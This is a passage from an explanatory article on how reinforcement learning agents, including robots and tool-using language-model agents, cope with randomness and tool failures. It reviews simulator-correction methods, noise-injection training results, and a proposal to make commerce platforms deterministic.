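At test time, Nikulski and colleagues supplied the true reward weights and the true move probability. The full method and USFA had the same training data, so most of the seven-point difference probably comes from the full method's ability to use that probability. USFA's value estimates were most accurate for a move probability slightly below 0.8, close to the average of the two values used in training.

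The result supports the idea that an agent may lack only a small piece of information about the test. But it provides little evidence about agents trained without slips, because every grid, in training and in the test, had slips on at least 5% of moves. A mistake beside the trap also lowers accuracy no more than a harmless one does, so the gap in the agents' scores could be larger or smaller than the seven-point gap in accuracy suggests.

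Nikulski and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much value the agent can lose. The bound grows with the difference between the test rules and the training rules and, like the first simulation lemma, is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, one term in the bound multiplies that difference by about two million times the largest reward, although no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward.

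### Correcting the simulator with data from the test environment

If the designer doesn't know the test noise, the robot can measure it. Desai and colleagues' method, stochastic grounded action transformation (SGAT), corrects a deterministic simulator in a repeated cycle:

1. The robot runs its current policy in the target environment and records what happens.
2. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict the range of likely next states after each action.
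3. A second network learns which simulator action would produce a given change of state.
4. Whenever the policy chooses an action in the simulator, the program draws a next state from the first network and substitutes the simulator action that leads there.
5. The policy trains in this corrected simulator, and the cycle starts again.

An older version, GAT, predicts only one next state in step 2, which can make an agent too cautious as well as too willing to take risks. For example, suppose one action always earns 1 point, while another earns 10 points with a 20% chance and loses 1 point otherwise. The second action is worth 1.2 points on average, but a model that keeps only the most likely outcome values it at −1, so the agent chooses the first.

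On a cliff task where some moves went in a random direction, GAT's agent always took the short path beside the drop, and SGAT's agent scored higher at every noise level between zero and complete randomness. Desai and colleagues then tested both methods on a small humanoid robot walking across artificial turf laid over foam. After two cycles, GAT's policy walked at 18.5 cm per second and fell in all ten attempts, while SGAT's walked at 18.0 cm per second and fell in one of ten. On flat ground, the two methods produced similar policies.

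Both methods used data from the target environment, so the experiment isolates the benefit of modelling randomness but isn't evidence for zero-shot transfer. With data from a few walks on the real surface, the designer no longer has to guess which disturbances matter.

### Language-model agents and failing tools

Agents built on language models often act by calling tools, such as search engines or booking systems. If a tool sometimes times out, the same call can have different results, which is a form of transition randomness. These agents often train without this randomness. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) write in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that deterministic environments cover most practical cases of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

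The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gives all the scores needed to separate the performance drop from the transfer gap. It compares the same model trained with and without noise. The noise included unclear or changing user requests and failed, inconsistent or incomplete tool results.

| Test | Trained and tested without noise | Trained without, tested with | Trained and tested with | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
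|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 28.6 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| Tau2Bench | 87.1 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 24.9 | 4.9 |

Training with noise would have avoided 47% of the drop on VitaBench and 20% of the larger drop on Tau2Bench. It did not visibly lower scores on the clean tests, where the noise-trained model scored 29.3 on VitaBench and 88.2 on Tau2Bench.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar training method in more detail. Training starts without noise. When the difference in success rate between clean and noisy attempts at the same task falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes the noise harder and more common. At most half of the attempts are noisy. In selecting which attempts to reinforce, the program compares noisy attempts only with one another, since otherwise an attempt could look bad merely because its tools had failed.

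Chen and colleagues compared this method with GSPO, the algorithm it builds on, which they trained without noise. Averaged over six noisy tests, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.9 before training, 22.1 after clean training and 25.9 after noisy training. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.5, 27.5 and 32.1. Clean training gave most of the benefit, and noise added about 4 to 5 points. Even the clean training wasn't strictly deterministic, because a language model plays the user in these tasks. The two studies also aren't independent, because the company Meituan took part in both.

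Clean training can also make an agent worse at handling failures. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one 3-billion-parameter model. Some were trained on clean examples and others on examples altered with typing errors, misleading tool descriptions or duplicate tools. None were trained on tool errors. In the test, the first tool call always failed, and the agent got credit if its next call was correct. The last column here is calculated from the published accuracy losses.

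| Training after the starting model | Correct without errors | Correct after a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, half altered examples | 65.8% | 42.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Reinforcement learning on clean examples raised accuracy by 3 points when no error occurred but lowered it by about 5 points after an error. Imitating clean examples left the model almost unable to recover from errors. The altered examples helped even though they contained no tool errors, apparently because they made the agent more persistent. The agent trained on clean examples made no further tool call in 47% of its failures after an error, compared with 34% for the agent trained on altered examples.

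This test favours persistence, because a correct second call always earns credit. It doesn't show whether an agent would stop calling a tool that stayed broken. It also has no comparison agent trained with tool errors, so the transfer gap is unknown.

Too much noise in training can lower an agent's scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with tools that failed at random, then tested it with tools that always worked. Its scores held steady at training failure rates up to 5% but fell clearly at 10%, because the agent completed too few tasks to learn from. The same difficulty gives clean training its advantage in the Indoor-Training Effect, although here the test had no failures to prepare for.

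A designer can use logged errors to choose which kinds of failure to add to training. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. It sorted the errors into eight types and injected those types during training. This method helps only if the tools in the test environment fail in similar ways.

### Making the test environment deterministic

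The opposite approach is to remove randomness from the environments where agents will work. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026), researchers at the online marketplace company Alibaba, propose this for online commerce. Platforms would give agents stable answers to repeated queries, rank results by relevance without shuffling, let agents independently check facts such as stock and price, and respond within a promised time.

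Their main argument concerns long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability δ, then all k steps succeed with probability δᵏ. For example, an agent that finds a supplier, compares offers, asks about changes, negotiates, pays and checks delivery must complete six steps. It succeeds at all six 53% of the time if δ is 0.9, and 26% of the time if δ is 0.8.

The proposal's advantage over training with noise is that nobody has to predict the disturbances, and one improvement to a platform helps every agent that uses it. Ding and Wang also point out that even a heavily randomised simulator can produce only the kinds of event its designers thought to include. If the test environment does become deterministic, the proof that no single policy suits every possible noise level no longer matters.

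But the formula is about reliability more than determinism. Ding and Wang define δ as the chance that a response is correct, and note that a platform which always returns the same wrong answer has a δ of zero. Such a platform is deterministic. A platform can also vary its answers and still have a high δ if they are all correct.

The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent can make r attempts at each step, and the attempts are independent, it completes the task with probability

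[1 − (1 − δ)ʳ]ᵏ

With δ at 0.9 and six steps, allowing two attempts per step raises the success rate for the whole task from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and request limits leave little room for retries. The agent must also notice a failure before it can retry, and a wrong price is much harder to notice than a timeout. But their claim that better environments bring exponential gains while more robust agents bring at most linear ones doesn't follow, because raising the success rate of each step has the same effect on the whole task whether the platform or the agent is responsible.

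Failures may also cluster in the same sessions. If every step works in 90% of sessions and no step works in the rest, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole six-step task. Ding and Wang allow for this case in their analysis.

They limit their claims to tasks whose results someone can verify through payment, delivery or a similar check. Even in these tasks, a platform can keep its search results constant but can't control the weather that delays a shipment, and such control does not help a robot on a wet floor.

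The change would also have drawbacks. Human shoppers benefit from personalised results, so Ding and Wang suggest a separate interface for agents. Small and new sellers would lose the exposure they get when a platform sometimes shuffles its rankings. Smaller platforms might not be able to afford the new systems, which could concentrate trade on a few large platforms. Ding and Wang acknowledge that they have no answer to the concerns this raises for competition regulators.

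They describe an experiment that would test the formula but have not run it. It would replace the correct tool responses in a retail benchmark with plausible wrong ones 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the time, for three types of agent. For a six-step task, the formula predicts success rates of 100, 74, 53, 26 and 12% at those error rates. The plan doesn't include agents trained with the same errors, so the experiment could measure how much unreliable tools lower success rates, but not how much of that loss training could prevent.
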